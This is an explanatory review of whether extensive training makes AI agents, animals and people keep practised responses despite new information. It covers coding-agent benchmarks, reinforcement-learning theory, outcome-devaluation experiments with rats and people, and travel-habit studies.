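# Do heavily trained AI agents stop looking for and using new information?

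## What habit-like behaviour means and how to tell it from efficiency

Habit-like behaviour in an AI agent means continuing a practised response when available information shows that another response would now be better. The term refers only to what the agent does, not to any inner experience. People with strong habits often act without checking whether circumstances have changed, and long training might have a similar effect on AI agents. An agent could stop looking for new information, or it could have the information and still act as before.

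For example, Python programmers could once sort numbers into bins with scipy.histogram, a function in the scientific library SciPy. SciPy's developers removed it from the library's main namespace, and users now have to call numpy.histogram, from the library NumPy. A coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps) that learned from older code may keep writing the old call. It may never have opened the release notes, or it may have had them in its prompt and written the old call anyway.

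*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 270 changes to Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023 and newer than the models' training data. The models were asked to write code for each change. When the prompt included only a short description of the change, about 25% of the answers ignored the change. With full documentation in the prompt, that fell to about 7%. In one failure, GPT-4o mini was asked to demonstrate the new function numpy.unique_values, but it called the older numpy.unique and stored the result in a variable named "unique_values".

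This is weaker evidence of habit than it appears. Of the 195 failures that remained under the best prompts, only 16.4% used nothing but the function that the update had replaced. Others left out the requested change or invented functions, which a small model that reads documentation badly would also do. The models are also old by now, and nobody varied how much training they had received.

### Where a practised response comes from

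An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In a small program, the policy can be a table with a row for each situation. In a language model, it is encoded in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An agent with a cached policy repeats a stored response instead of working out each time what the action will lead to.

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Developers then often add supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers or sequences of actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent makes its own attempts rather than copying examples, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes actions that are followed by reward more likely. GRPO, a common form of RL for language models, samples a group of attempts at one problem and reinforces those that score above the group's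 average.

Reinforcement learning could train an agent to stop checking for new information. For example, a training environment in which nothing ever changes might give a reward of 1 for a right answer and deduct 10% for pausing to check (the numbers are invented). If every attempt succeeds and half the group checks, the attempts with checks earn 0.9 and the others earn 1, for an average of 0.95. GRPO then makes checking less likely because those attempts score below average, which is the right result within that environment. Supervised fine-tuning can have the same effect without any reward if the example sequences contain no checks.

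All of this is in-weights learning, in which the model answers from associations stored during training. In in-context learning, the model adapts to examples or experience in its input while its weights stay the same. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) gives a simple way to tell the two apart: when a new conversation starts with nothing carried over, only what is stored in the weights remains. In the histogram example, the old call comes from the weights and the correction comes from the context, so the agent's action depends on which has the stronger influence.

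RL theory also distinguishes between model-free and model-based learning. ("Model" here means a model of the environment, not a language model.) A model-free learner stores how much reward each action has brought, while a model-based learner stores what each action leads to and what those outcomes are worth, and uses this to plan when it has to choose. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) explain the trade-off in *Predictive representations*. Looking up a stored value is fast. But if someone blocks a corridor in a maze, a model-based learner can correct one fact and plan again, while a model-free learner has to relearn the values for every junction that leads towards the corridor.

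Even a single stored value takes time to correct. A standard model-free rule, Q-learning, moves the value a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest result. With one-step tasks and a fraction of 10%:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

Suppose the familiar action has a stored value of 10, an alternative has a stored value of 5, and the familiar action suddenly stops producing any reward. Each failure lowers its value by a tenth, to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29, so an agent that always picks the action with the higher value switches only after seven failures. Repeating a response after feedback shows that it no longer works is called perseveration, and here it happens because the stored value falls gradually.

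By the same arithmetic, if the value had already settled at 10, another million rewarded trials would leave it at 10, and the agent would still need seven failures. So although cached values explain why a learner adapts slowly, they do not by themselves explain why overtraining (training that continues well after performance has levelled off) should make it adapt even more slowly.

Some psychologists explain habits as links between cues and behaviours rather than as stored values. *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2021) describes both the cached-value account and this older one, in which repetition strengthens the link whatever the behaviour earns. It gives the example of Mark Rutte, then Dutch prime minister, who told the public at a COVID-19 press conference not to shake hands and then shook hands with the medical expert he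 welcomed on stage, though a single handshake fits either account. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have recently questioned whether habits and model-free learning are the same thing. But in the equation that Zhang and colleagues use, habit strength also rises quickly and then levels off, so further repetition adds less and less.

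These labels are harder to apply to language models. GRPO is a model-free training procedure because it only makes rewarded outputs more likely, yet the model it produces may write out the consequences of several options before it acts. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which GPT-3 showed signs of planning in a choice task presented as text. Knowing how developers trained an agent therefore does not settle whether its policy is cached, and finding out requires changing something and observing how the agent responds.

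### Not looking and not using

Information search means taking actions to learn something, such as asking a question, reading a file or querying a database. Information use means changing an action or answer because of information the agent has received. An agent that opens the release notes and still writes scipy.histogram has searched without using what it found. Another agent might never open the notes but follow them if they were given to it. Pasting the documentation into the prompt would help the second agent but not the first.

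*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) counted both failures in agents built on GPT-5-mini, using 30 failed runs from each of two benchmarks. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent never acquired the information it needed in 8 runs, and in 20 it acted against information already in its context. On AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, the counts were 11 and 10. One AppWorld agent, asked to delete a payment card across applications, deleted it in one app and never looked at the others. The samples are small, and another language model labelled the AppWorld runs, so the exact shares deserve little weight.

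Other benchmarks give different proportions. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) finds that failure to find evidence accounts for 51.6% to 64.1% of errors in five of six search agents. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which studies agents that answer questions from document collections, finds that the errors of stronger models shift towards reaching the right page but still answering wrongly. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes agents that discover a ready-made solution but don't use it. A study that counted only searches would miss many of these failures.

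None of these comparisons varied the amount of training, so they cannot distinguish habit from other causes. Jiang and colleagues point to two ordinary causes: the decisive fact often appeared many steps earlier or was inside a long, noisy response.

The two failures may also reinforce each other. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) used *LibEvoBench* to test models on functions from 29 versions of three Python libraries. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on functions that had not, and naming the required version in the prompt did not help. Describing the wanted function without naming it raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues argue that a coding agent looks up documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, and a familiar call that still runs produces no error message to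 reveal one. If they are right, agents search least in some of the cases where searching would help most. However, they tested the models without tools, so they did not observe whether agents behave this way.

### When skipping the check is sensible

An experienced programmer does not reread the manual before every line, and an agent that did so would be slow and expensive. Checking is worth its cost when

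probability of a change × loss it would cause > cost of checking

Suppose an agent loses 10 points if it acts on outdated information and 1 point each time it checks for changes. If there is a 5% chance that the information has changed, a check prevents an average loss of only 0.5 points, so a sensible agent skips it. At 20%, a check prevents an average loss of 2 points, so the agent should check. Checking breaks even at 10%.

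This assumes that the agent acts on what it finds. If it does so only half the time, the check at 20% saves 1 instead of 2, which is only as much as the check itself uses. An agent that uses information badly therefore has less reason to gather any, so agents may search less because they fail to use what they find.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, based a theory of animal habit on a similar comparison. Their simulated animal keeps a range of plausible values for each action as well as an average. Before acting, it estimates how much it would gain from knowing an action's exact value. This knowledge helps only if it would change the animal's choice, so the estimated gain shrinks as the ranges overlap less. The animal deliberates if the gain exceeds the reward it could have earned elsewhere in that time.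 Otherwise, it uses the cached average.

This supplies what the simple stored value lacked. Even after the average has settled, further practice can keep narrowing the range around it, and a more certain agent has less reason to deliberate. That is reasonable while conditions stay the same, but the certainty comes from past conditions and can mislead the agent once they change. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge one such case. If someone only tells the subject that things have changed, the cached values stay as they were, and so does the estimate of what deliberation would gain. The agent's method of weighing that gain against the time deliberation takes is still sound, but its estimate of the gain is out of date.

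Language-model agents have shown something similar. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave agents a data file of unknown format, with a name that hinted at the format. The agent could test a feature of the format or write its code straight away, and each test or coding attempt reduced the final reward. Agents trained with standard RL did not learn to adjust their testing to how likely each format was. They chose better when the prompt included probabilities estimated by a small separate predictor, and GRPO training with those probabilities in the prompt improved them further. In a toy version of the problem, even the small model Qwen3-8B could follow the best rule once it had the probabilities. So the agents could weigh probabilities against lost reward reasonably well, but standard RL had not given them the probabilities.

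A low rate of checking is evidence of rigidity only if it stays low when the agent can see that a change has become more likely or that missing one would do more harm. Checking less can even be an improvement. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior*, between 57.9% and 74.0% of the search episodes that followed an agent's first relevant find added no new evidence.

### A score, and a test that could convince

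Context sensitivity is the degree to which an agent changes its behaviour when relevant circumstances change and keeps it the same when they do not. A simple score is the probability that the agent takes the new action when circumstances have changed, minus the probability that it takes the new action when they have not. Because of the subtraction, an agent that always takes the new action scores 0, as does one that always takes the old action.

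In a made-up example, a lightly trained agent takes the new action in 70% of changed cases and 10% of unchanged ones, for a score of 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. After heavy training, it does so in 30% of changed cases and 5% of unchanged ones, and its score falls to 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. The heavily trained agent makes fewer needless switches but misses far more real changes.

Average accuracy can completely hide this loss of context sensitivity. If only 5% of cases involve a change, the lightly trained agent acts correctly 89% of the time and the more rigid, heavily trained agent about 92%. If 20% of cases involve a change, the lightly trained agent does better, at 86% against 82%. Training that reduces context sensitivity will therefore raise scores on benchmarks where little changes.

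A convincing test needs all four probabilities in that example, measured in a changed and an unchanged condition for agents that differ only in the amount of training. Schulz and Scheuber propose such a test but have not run it. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then make one of the rewards worthless, which psychologists call outcome devaluation. They would then test both copies without feedback, so that neither could learn from the test. Because language models pick their words partly at random, the comparison needs many repeated runs.

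The comparison needs a few more controls to rule out other explanations for a difference. The briefly trained copy must already have mastered the task, because comparing a novice with an expert reveals little about overtraining. The heavily trained copy must still be able to perform the new action on request, because long training can damage an agent's abilities in general, and that damage could be mistaken for habit. To separate failures to look for information from failures to use it, the experimenter can put the news of the change directly in the agent's view in one version of the test and in a file that the agent has to open in another. Two commercial models of different ages can't serve as the briefly and heavily trained copies, because they also differ in size, data and training method.

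## Lever presses after the reward loses its value

Schulz and Scheuber propose testing AI agents with outcome devaluation, a test that Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe the usual procedure in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. First, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, while the rat has no access to the lever, the experimenters devalue the pellets by letting it eat its fill or making it feel sick after eating them. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food.

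The experimenters withhold the food so that the rat cannot learn from the test. It already knows that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant, and it has to combine these facts.

A model-free learner has not pressed the lever since the pellets became unpleasant, so its stored value for pressing is unchanged and it presses as before. A model-based learner presses less from the start. Because the rat has already learned that the food is bad, the test measures its use of information rather than its search for it.

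### Rats after moderate and extensive training

Moderately trained rats press a lever less for a devalued food than for one they still want, but extensively trained rats keep pressing for the devalued food. Adams reported this in 1982, and Dickinson called the growing independence of an action from its outcome "behavioural autonomy" in *Actions and habits* (1985).

The effect does not always replicate. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, cite many studies in which actions stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. In one classic experiment, rats learned two actions, each of which earned a different food. After long training, the experimenters paired one food with a toxin, and the rats performed the action that had earned it less often.

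The rats in such experiments often did not stop pressing the lever completely, which some researchers took as a sign of habit. Eder and Dignath suggest that the rats may instead have been testing whether pressing would still produce nothing. They also suggest that the food may have kept some of its value, since a rat can refuse poisoned food before it has eaten enough to develop a full aversion.

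Overtraining seems to produce habits more readily when the rat has only one action available, and when rewards become available after intervals of time rather than after a fixed number of presses. The theory of Keramati and colleagues, in which an animal deliberates only if better knowledge could change its choice, could explain why having a single action matters. If two actions are equally good, their ranges of plausible values keep overlapping however long training lasts, so deliberation stays worthwhile and the simulated animal remains sensitive to devaluation.

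Keramati and colleagues also report that rats in a T-shaped maze often pause at the junction and turn their heads from one option to the other before choosing. They do this much less after extensive training. If the pauses reflect planning, as some researchers believe, then a well-trained rat has largely stopped comparing its options before it acts.

### People after one day and three days

In 2009, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported the same overtraining effect in people. Participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys in response to fractal images to earn two kinds of snack. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 trained for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In the test, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

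Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by overtraining people, and failed each time. In the first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised with each signal twice and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told participants that wrist would get no more shocks, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for that side. The second experiment used a loud noise instead of a shock. The third used a "slips-of-action" task, in which participants must stop responding for rewards that now lose them points.

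Thirty-three attempts is not much practice, so the last two experiments are a better test of overtraining. They repeated the comparison between one day and three days of training for snacks, and participants adjusted to the devaluation after either amount of training. These failures are hard to blame on sample size alone, because the original effect was so large that 16 people in total should have been enough to find it again, and de Wit and colleagues aimed for at least 24 in each group.

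Two later teams also failed to replicate the effect (*The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026). Pool and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment at several laboratories. Gera and colleagues (2023) ran it in a scanner, which could matter because scanning is stressful and stress may favour habits. In both studies, the two training groups reduced their pressing for the devalued snack by similar amounts.

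### Instant habits or a snack people still wanted

Pool's and Gera's teams then looked at individual participants and found that most people in both groups had barely adjusted. A minority who had adjusted a great deal accounted for the average reduction. Both teams concluded that the task forms habits so quickly that they reach full strength within one day, so two more days can't strengthen them.

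Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think the participants still wanted the food. They didn't have to eat what they earned during the test and could save it for later. Some may have stopped eating before they were full, and others may have pressed because they were bored. A person who presses a key to get a snack for the journey home is pursuing a goal, but the test counts this as habit.

Two experiments by Eder and Dignath support this concern. Participants learned which symbols went with which lemonades, and the experimenters later made one lemonade taste bad. When participants had to drink what they earned right after each block, the symbol for the bad lemonade no longer prompted them to work for it. When they could take their lemonade away in bottles, the symbol lost its effect in the first test block but regained it in the second.

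To test their explanation, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and registered their predictions in advance. They analysed data from 107 students, who pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars worth the same amount. A reward had a 1-in-10 chance of becoming available each second. The one-day group trained for two blocks and the three-day group for twelve. The experimenters then told participants that one of the two outcomes, such as gold, would reduce their earnings from then on. Participants rated how pleasant they found each outcome, then took a test with no rewards.

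Both groups sharply reduced their pressing for the outcome that now cost money, and the amount of training made no reliable difference. This matched the first prediction. The best statistical description split participants into two groups, with 71 people who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less, which contradicted the second prediction that everyone would fall into a single flexible group.

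About 56% of the one-day participants were in the strongly adjusting group, compared with 77% of the three-day participants, so the people with more practice were more flexible. A limit on how strong habits can get would not explain this difference. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that the three-day participants knew the task better and were less confused by the announcement. Even the 36 participants in the less strongly adjusting group adjusted, on average, about as much as the flexible participants in the earlier snack studies.

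All three teams scored individuals in a way that also exaggerates habit. The score is the drop in pressing for the devalued outcome minus any drop for the other one. If one person goes from 20 presses to none for the devalued outcome, another goes from 2 to none, and both keep pressing for the other outcome as before, they score 20 and 2. The second person's score is close enough to zero to count as habit, although both people stopped pressing for the devalued outcome entirely. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found cases like this in their data.

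The evidence that failed devaluation caused the apparent habits is weaker. People who still rated the devalued outcome as pleasant did adjust less, but the correlation was only 0.32. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the snack data, they found correlations of 0.20 for Pool's study and 0.28 for Gera's. These correlations leave about nine tenths or more of the variation between people unexplained. The new experiment also changed both the reward, from food to money, and the way it was devalued, from eating to an announcement. It had no comparison group that used the old method.

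The results also do not rule out that the participants had formed habits. They could press at their own pace, and pressing for the wrong outcome seemed to cost them money, so someone with a strong urge to press would have had the time and a good reason to resist it.

### When there is no time to think

Hardwick and colleagues (2019) taught participants four pairings of a stimulus with a response, either in one session or over four days. They then changed the correct responses for two of the stimuli and controlled how long participants had to prepare each answer. When participants had less than about 600 milliseconds, those who had trained for four days gave the old response more often than those who had trained for one session. With more time, the difference disappeared.

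This suggests that, with practice, people prepare the old response quickly and replace it if they have time. Luque and colleagues (2020) found a related delay. When an outcome's value had changed, people were slower to give the correct new response, and the delay grew with training, but only under time pressure.

A deadline does not always reveal an effect of training, however. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022) had participants collect valuable ice creams from passing vehicles and leave the others. During training, participants had 600 milliseconds to decide, and some vehicles appeared three times as often as others. When the values later changed, participants made more mistakes, which is consistent with habit. But they made no more mistakes with the vehicles they had practised with most than with the others,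 even though they rated their responses to those vehicles as more automatic.

The type of response may explain the difference. Hardwick's participants had to replace one response with another, while Watson's only had to press a key or hold back. Du and Haith (2025) argue that choosing and preparing a response becomes habitual more easily than starting one. If so, experiments in which people only have to stop pressing, including all the snack experiments, could miss much of the effect of practice.

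Oh and Collins (2025), in *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, studied habits without a strict deadline or several days of training. Participants learned which keys moved an orange figure through a maze, over either 200 or 600 trials. They then learned to move a blue figure, for which the correct keys in two of the four maze arms were swapped. After that, the two figures appeared in random order. The figure turned black after the first step, so participants had to remember its colour. At the last step, they had three seconds to press as many keys as they liked.

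A slip is a key press that would have been right for the other figure. Oh and Collins combine the slips into a Habit Index:

Habit Index = (blue slips − ½ blue random errors) − (orange slips − ½ orange random errors)

Each term is a rate, and subtracting half the random errors removes slips that were only stray key presses. The index is positive when people slip towards the well-practised orange rules more often than away from them. Between 0.5 and 1 second into the response period, the index was 0.17 higher after 600 trials than after 200, which chance would rarely produce. In the last half second, the difference was only 0.016. As in Hardwick's experiment, the effect of extra practice faded with time.

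But most of the rise came from the heavily trained group getting better at the task they had practised, not from people still following the old rules. With more practice, slips for the orange figure fell by about 0.13. Slips for the blue figure rose by about 0.06, which could easily be chance.

This makes the Habit Index very different from the context-sensitivity score. Suppose that after 200 trials, people slip 30% of the time with the blue figure and 20% with the orange one, and make no other errors. (These starting rates are invented.) After 600 trials, the rates are 36% and 7%. The Habit Index rises from 0.10 to 0.29. Context sensitivity also rises, from 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 to 0.64 − 0.07 = 0.57, so by that measure the extra training made people more responsive to which figure they were controlling.

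Another weakness of the experiment is that Oh and Collins excluded about half of the participants, many of whom had pressed keys indiscriminately or repeated the same mistake. In a follow-up, they added a small penalty for wrong answers. Far fewer people responded carelessly, but the overtraining effect became harder to detect. Like the money experiment, the result suggests that people can suppress a practised response when they have a reason to.

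### Cached values, repetition and simplicity

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that a planning system and a system of cached values can each control behavior, and that the one with the less uncertain estimate does so. With practice, the cached values become more certain and control behavior more often, so they are in control by the time the experimenter devalues the food. Keramati and colleagues extended this idea to include the time that planning takes.

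In *Habits without values* (2019), Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed a model in which repetition alone strengthens a habit, as in the older account of links between cues and behaviours. In their model, reward affects habits only indirectly, by leading the planning system to keep choosing the action.

The two accounts differ on whether an action becomes a habit if someone repeats it many times for no reward. Under Miller's account it would, because repetition alone is enough, whereas cached values would give the person no reason to prefer it. Rats choosing between two options with changing payoffs tend to repeat their earlier choices regardless of reward, which is some evidence for Miller's account. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model resembles this account because it works without a reward.

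Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, explain habit as a result of keeping behaviour simple. Their agent has two neural networks that receive the same inputs. A control network chooses every action. A default network learns to imitate it, but noise on its connections limits how complicated its behaviour can become. Training maximises

reward − λ × (complexity of the default + difference between control and default)

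where λ sets the weight of the two penalties. The control network can always overrule the default, but it pays a penalty for doing so. The default therefore absorbs whatever the agent does most often.

In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two goals the agent had to reach, and it indicated the same goal 90% of the time. The default network learned to ignore the cue. When Moskovitz and colleagues disabled the control network, the agent still received the cue but went to the common goal even when the cue indicated the other one.

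They then simulated a lever press. Pressing earned 1 point half the time, an average of 0.5, and a second action, "leisure", always earned 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the rules changed for another 750, and the researchers measured how often the agent was still pressing at the end.

The simulations included two kinds of change modelled on animal experiments. In an omission test, the subject earns the reward by not performing the old action. In the simulated version, pressing was never rewarded and the average reward for leisure rose to 0.6. In contingency degradation, rewards arrive whether or not the subject acts, and extensively trained animals are slower to stop responding. The simulated version was closer to simply withdrawing the reward, because pressing earned nothing while leisure still earned 0.1.

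The longer the agent had trained under the old rules, the more it kept pressing after the change. The effect was weaker when Moskovitz and colleagues removed the default network, so in this simulation that network caused at least part of the persistence.

Their equations show why. If the default stays fixed, the best policy for the control network is

odds of pressing = default odds × e^((value of pressing − value of leisure) / 0.1)

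where 0.1 is the weight on differing from the default. During training, pressing is worth 0.4 more than leisure, which multiplies the odds by about 55. Even with a default that presses only half the time, the agent should therefore press on 98% of trials. Its visible behaviour can level off early while the default is still catching up, and that gives further training something to change. A cached value that has already settled at its average offers no such room.

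After the rules change, the same formula gives these rates of pressing:

| How often the default presses | Agent's pressing when leisure is worth 0.1 more | Agent's pressing when leisure is worth 0.6 more |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 87% | 4.5% |
| 99% | 97% | 20% |

The middle column corresponds to the simulated degradation and the last to omission. These rates apply only just after the change, because the default in the simulation keeps learning and gradually loses influence. They also show that persistence should depend heavily on how much the agent gains by stopping. An agent with a strong default might ignore a small loss and respond to a large one, so a test with only one reward size could make it look either rigid or flexible.

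The simplicity penalty can also help an agent learn. After practising some goals in a set of connected rooms, an agent with the penalty found routes to new goals faster than one without it. Moskovitz and colleagues accept that the penalty also makes the agent slower to adapt when a long-practised action is no longer worthwhile, but argue that it helps on average.

The lever-press result cannot show which account is right, because Miller's model also predicts that longer training makes pressing persist. The simulation also differs from a devaluation test because the agent kept receiving feedback after the change, so its persistence is perseveration. The rats in Adams's experiments never had the chance to learn from a bad pellet at the lever. The simulated networks were also tiny, with five hidden units each and two actions to choose from.

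## Travellers who look up less information

The subjects in the lever-press experiments already knew that the food had lost its value. A habit could also keep people from getting new information. A commuter who drives every day, for example, may never hear about a new bus route unless they look for one.

*Habit, information acquisition, and the process of making travel mode choices* (Verplanken, Aarts and Van Knippenberg, 1997) reports three studies of how people with strong and weak habits choose between ways of travelling. How often someone has driven is a poor measure of habit, because a person can think the choice over each time and still take the car. Verplanken's group had therefore developed another measure, which Davidov (2007) describes in *Explaining habits in a new context*. Participants read a list of imaginary trips, such as grocery shopping, a visit to relatives or an evening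 in a bar, and say under time pressure how they would travel. Someone who names the car for eight trips out of ten has a car-habit score of 80%.

The three studies looked at information about the circumstances of a journey and the available ways of making it. Participants with a strong habit acquired less information than those with a weak one, and they chose in simpler ways.

The researchers then tried to break the effect of habit. When they made participants accountable for their choices, people acquired more information. But the effect of accountability did not detectably differ between people with strong and weak habits, so it did not close the gap between them. The researchers also got participants to pay more attention to how they were choosing. This cancelled the effect of habit at first, but the effect returned later in the same series of choices. People with strong habits were apparently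 able to search as much as the others, but did so only for a while.

Searching less is not necessarily a mistake. A driver who would take the car whatever the bus timetable says gains nothing by reading it.

### Seeing the forecast and ignoring it

A companion study, *Habit and information use in travel mode choices* (Aarts, Verplanken and Van Knippenberg, 1997), gave 82 students information about the circumstances of various journeys, so they didn't need to search for it, and asked them to judge how they would travel. The study then used a separate regression for each student to estimate how much each piece of information affected that student's judgments.

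Suppose two students rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to cycle. The first gives an 8 for dry days and a 3 for wet ones, while the second gives a 7 and a 6. The regression assigns rain a weight of −5 for the first student and −1 for the second. Both saw the same forecast, but the second student used it much less.

Students with stronger habits used the information less elaborately, and making students accountable did not change this. In different experiments, people with strong travel habits looked up less information and used less of what they received, but the results do not show whether the same individuals did both.

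Both findings about habit are correlations. The researchers manipulated accountability and attention, but the participants arrived with their habits already formed. People who drive everywhere may live far from a bus stop or care less about how they travel. They may also have compared the options years ago and made their choice then.

Another problem is that a high habit score and a low use of information may partly be the same fact measured twice. Someone who names the car for ten very different trips has already shown that the destination makes little difference to their choice. Davidov cites a statistical analysis that separates the habit score from people's intentions, but that doesn't remove the overlap with information use.

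### Routines trained in the laboratory

Researchers can avoid the problem of existing differences by creating the habit themselves. In *When prior knowledge overrules new evidence*, Betsch, Brinkmann and colleagues (1998) had participants choose repeatedly among three options that differed in several respects. They set the payoffs so that one option was usually the best, and participants came to choose it about 65% of the time. A week later, participants worked on similar problems in which the payoffs favoured abandoning that option.

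When they had plenty of time, their choices matched the new payoffs almost perfectly. Under greater time pressure, they were more likely to return to the familiar option despite the evidence against it. This resembles Hardwick's finding that a practised response reappears when people have too little time to replace it.

Participants who leaned towards the old choice could still adapt their decision strategy to the time available, for instance by judging the options on the most important feature instead of weighing all of them. But everyone in this experiment learned the routine, so the experiment does not show what more practice would do.

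Betsch, Haberstroh and colleagues (1998), in *The Pros and Cons of Expertise*, did vary the amount of practice. Participants repeatedly decided what to acquire and what to dispose of in a computer simulation. Some repeated a routine often enough to make it strong, while others learned only a weak one. A week later, the researchers changed the simulated world so that the routine no longer made sense, and recorded how long each person kept following it. Participants were under no time pressure and could consider evidence that reliably showed the routine was out of date.

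Participants with strong routines kept them longer. This is the best evidence here that practice itself slows adaptation, because the researchers controlled how much practice they got. The experiment is also similar to the test that Schulz and Scheuber propose for AI agents.

The delay did not hurt the strong-routine group in the long run. Betsch and colleagues suggest that its members also understood the simulated world better, which made up for their slow start. A test that ended soon after the change would have detected only the delay caused by their extra practice.

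The length of the delay does not show whether participants did not look at the new evidence or looked at it but gave it too little weight.

### When a delay is reasonable

A slow response to change can also be the right one. *Has the World Changed?* (2015), another laboratory study of routines, notes that routines protect people from overreacting when results vary by chance. Its participants chose between four decks of cards with unknown gains and losses, where a loss from a good deck may be only bad luck.

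Suppose a familiar deck wins 80% of the time, but would win only 40% of the time if someone had changed it. A loss is then three times as likely with a changed deck (60% against 20%). A player who starts out 1% sure that the deck has changed should be 21% sure after three losses in a row, and 71% sure after five. A player who has seen the deck stay the same for much longer might start at 0.1%. That player should be only 20% sure after five losses, and would need about two more to be as sure as the first player was after five.

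Statisticians call such a starting expectation a prior. A long period of stability is a good reason for a strong prior, so a careful reasoner would show some extra delay after long practice. This defence is weaker for the simulation in *The Pros and Cons of Expertise*, where the new evidence was reliable, though participants still had to work out that it was.

Expertise can also make people less rigid. Bilalić and colleagues (2008) gave chess players problems in which a familiar solution distracted them from a better one. The familiar solution lowered the experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations below them in skill, but the effect was weaker in more expert players.

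This result is correlational, since researchers can't assign people to become chess masters. But chess masters have seen a huge variety of positions, while the participants in Betsch's simulation repeated one routine. Extra practice may have opposite effects depending on whether it only repeats the same response or also includes cases that need a different one.

### After moving house

If familiar surroundings trigger a habit, a change of surroundings should weaken it. Verplanken, Walker and colleagues call this the habit discontinuity hypothesis in *Context change and travel mode choice* (2008). They argue that after a disruption such as moving house, people think about their choices again for a time, and their values then have more influence.

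They found that people with strong environmental attitudes drove less, but only if they had moved recently. *Habit discontinuity, self-activation, and the diminishing influence of context change* (2016) examined the same question with survey data from 18,053 people in the UK. As its title indicates, it describes the influence of a context change as diminishing, which would fit a temporary effect of moving.

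Another possible explanation is that people choose where they move. Someone who cares about the environment may pick a home near a railway station. They would then drive less because of where they live, even if the move itself had no effect on their habits.

Davidov starts from an economic theory by George Stigler and Gary Becker, in which habits save people the effort of gathering information. After a temporary change, keeping the old habit may still take the least effort. After a permanent one, people can recover the time spent searching over many trips. If finding a better route takes 30 minutes and saves 5 minutes per journey, the traveller recovers that time after six journeys. A visitor staying for two days might sensibly not bother, while a new resident should. The theory predicts that old habits will not determine how people travel after they move house.

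To test this, Davidov followed 169 people who moved to Stuttgart. Before the move, they completed the test of imaginary trips, which here measured their habit of using public transport. Afterwards, 79 received a package from the local transport company with a map, a timetable, price information and a free day ticket. The other 90 received nothing. Two to three weeks later, participants reported how they had travelled that day.

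After accounting for how many cars each household had, Davidov found no statistically significant evidence that the old habit carried over. Before this adjustment the link was significant, and people who had chosen public transport for all of the imaginary trips had about 3.6 times the odds of using it in Stuttgart, compared with people who had chosen it for none. Accounting for cars lowered this to about 2.3 times, and including education and gender as well lowered it to 2.1.

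The figures are too imprecise to support Davidov's conclusion that habit had no effect in the new setting. The 95% confidence interval around the last estimate runs from about 0.75 to 6 times the odds, which includes both no effect and a very large one.

Controlling for car ownership is reasonable, because having a car could explain people's travel both before and after the move. But the car may also help a driving habit survive the move, since people take the car with them. If so, controlling for ownership hides some of the habit's carry-over. Davidov also had no comparison group of people who had not moved, so the study cannot show that moving weakened the habit.

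Bamberg, Rölle and Weber (2003), in *Does habitual car use not lead to more resistance to change of travel mode?*, reached the same conclusion. They offered information and a free ticket to car users who had moved. Neither the users' past travel nor a direct measure of habit predicted how they travelled afterwards. The two studies tested such similar packages on recent movers that they may draw on the same project, so they may not be two independent failures to find a carry-over.

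### Information people receive and information they look for

In the Stuttgart study, people who said they had searched more for information about public transport before moving were no more likely to use public transport. Receiving the package, however, raised the odds of using it to about 2.5 times those of the comparison group, after allowing for habit and cars.

Much of the package's effect may have come from the free ticket and friendly welcome letter it included, so the result does not show that supplied information works better than information people find for themselves. Searching can also lead a person away from public transport. Someone who checks the timetable, finds that the bus takes twice as long, and drives instead has used the information well.

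In a Copenhagen trial, Thøgersen (2009) randomly gave some car drivers a free travel card for a month. The card changed behaviour only among drivers who had recently changed their home or workplace. Random assignment shows that the card caused this change. The difference between the two groups of drivers is still only a correlation, since they may also differ in age, income or distance from work.

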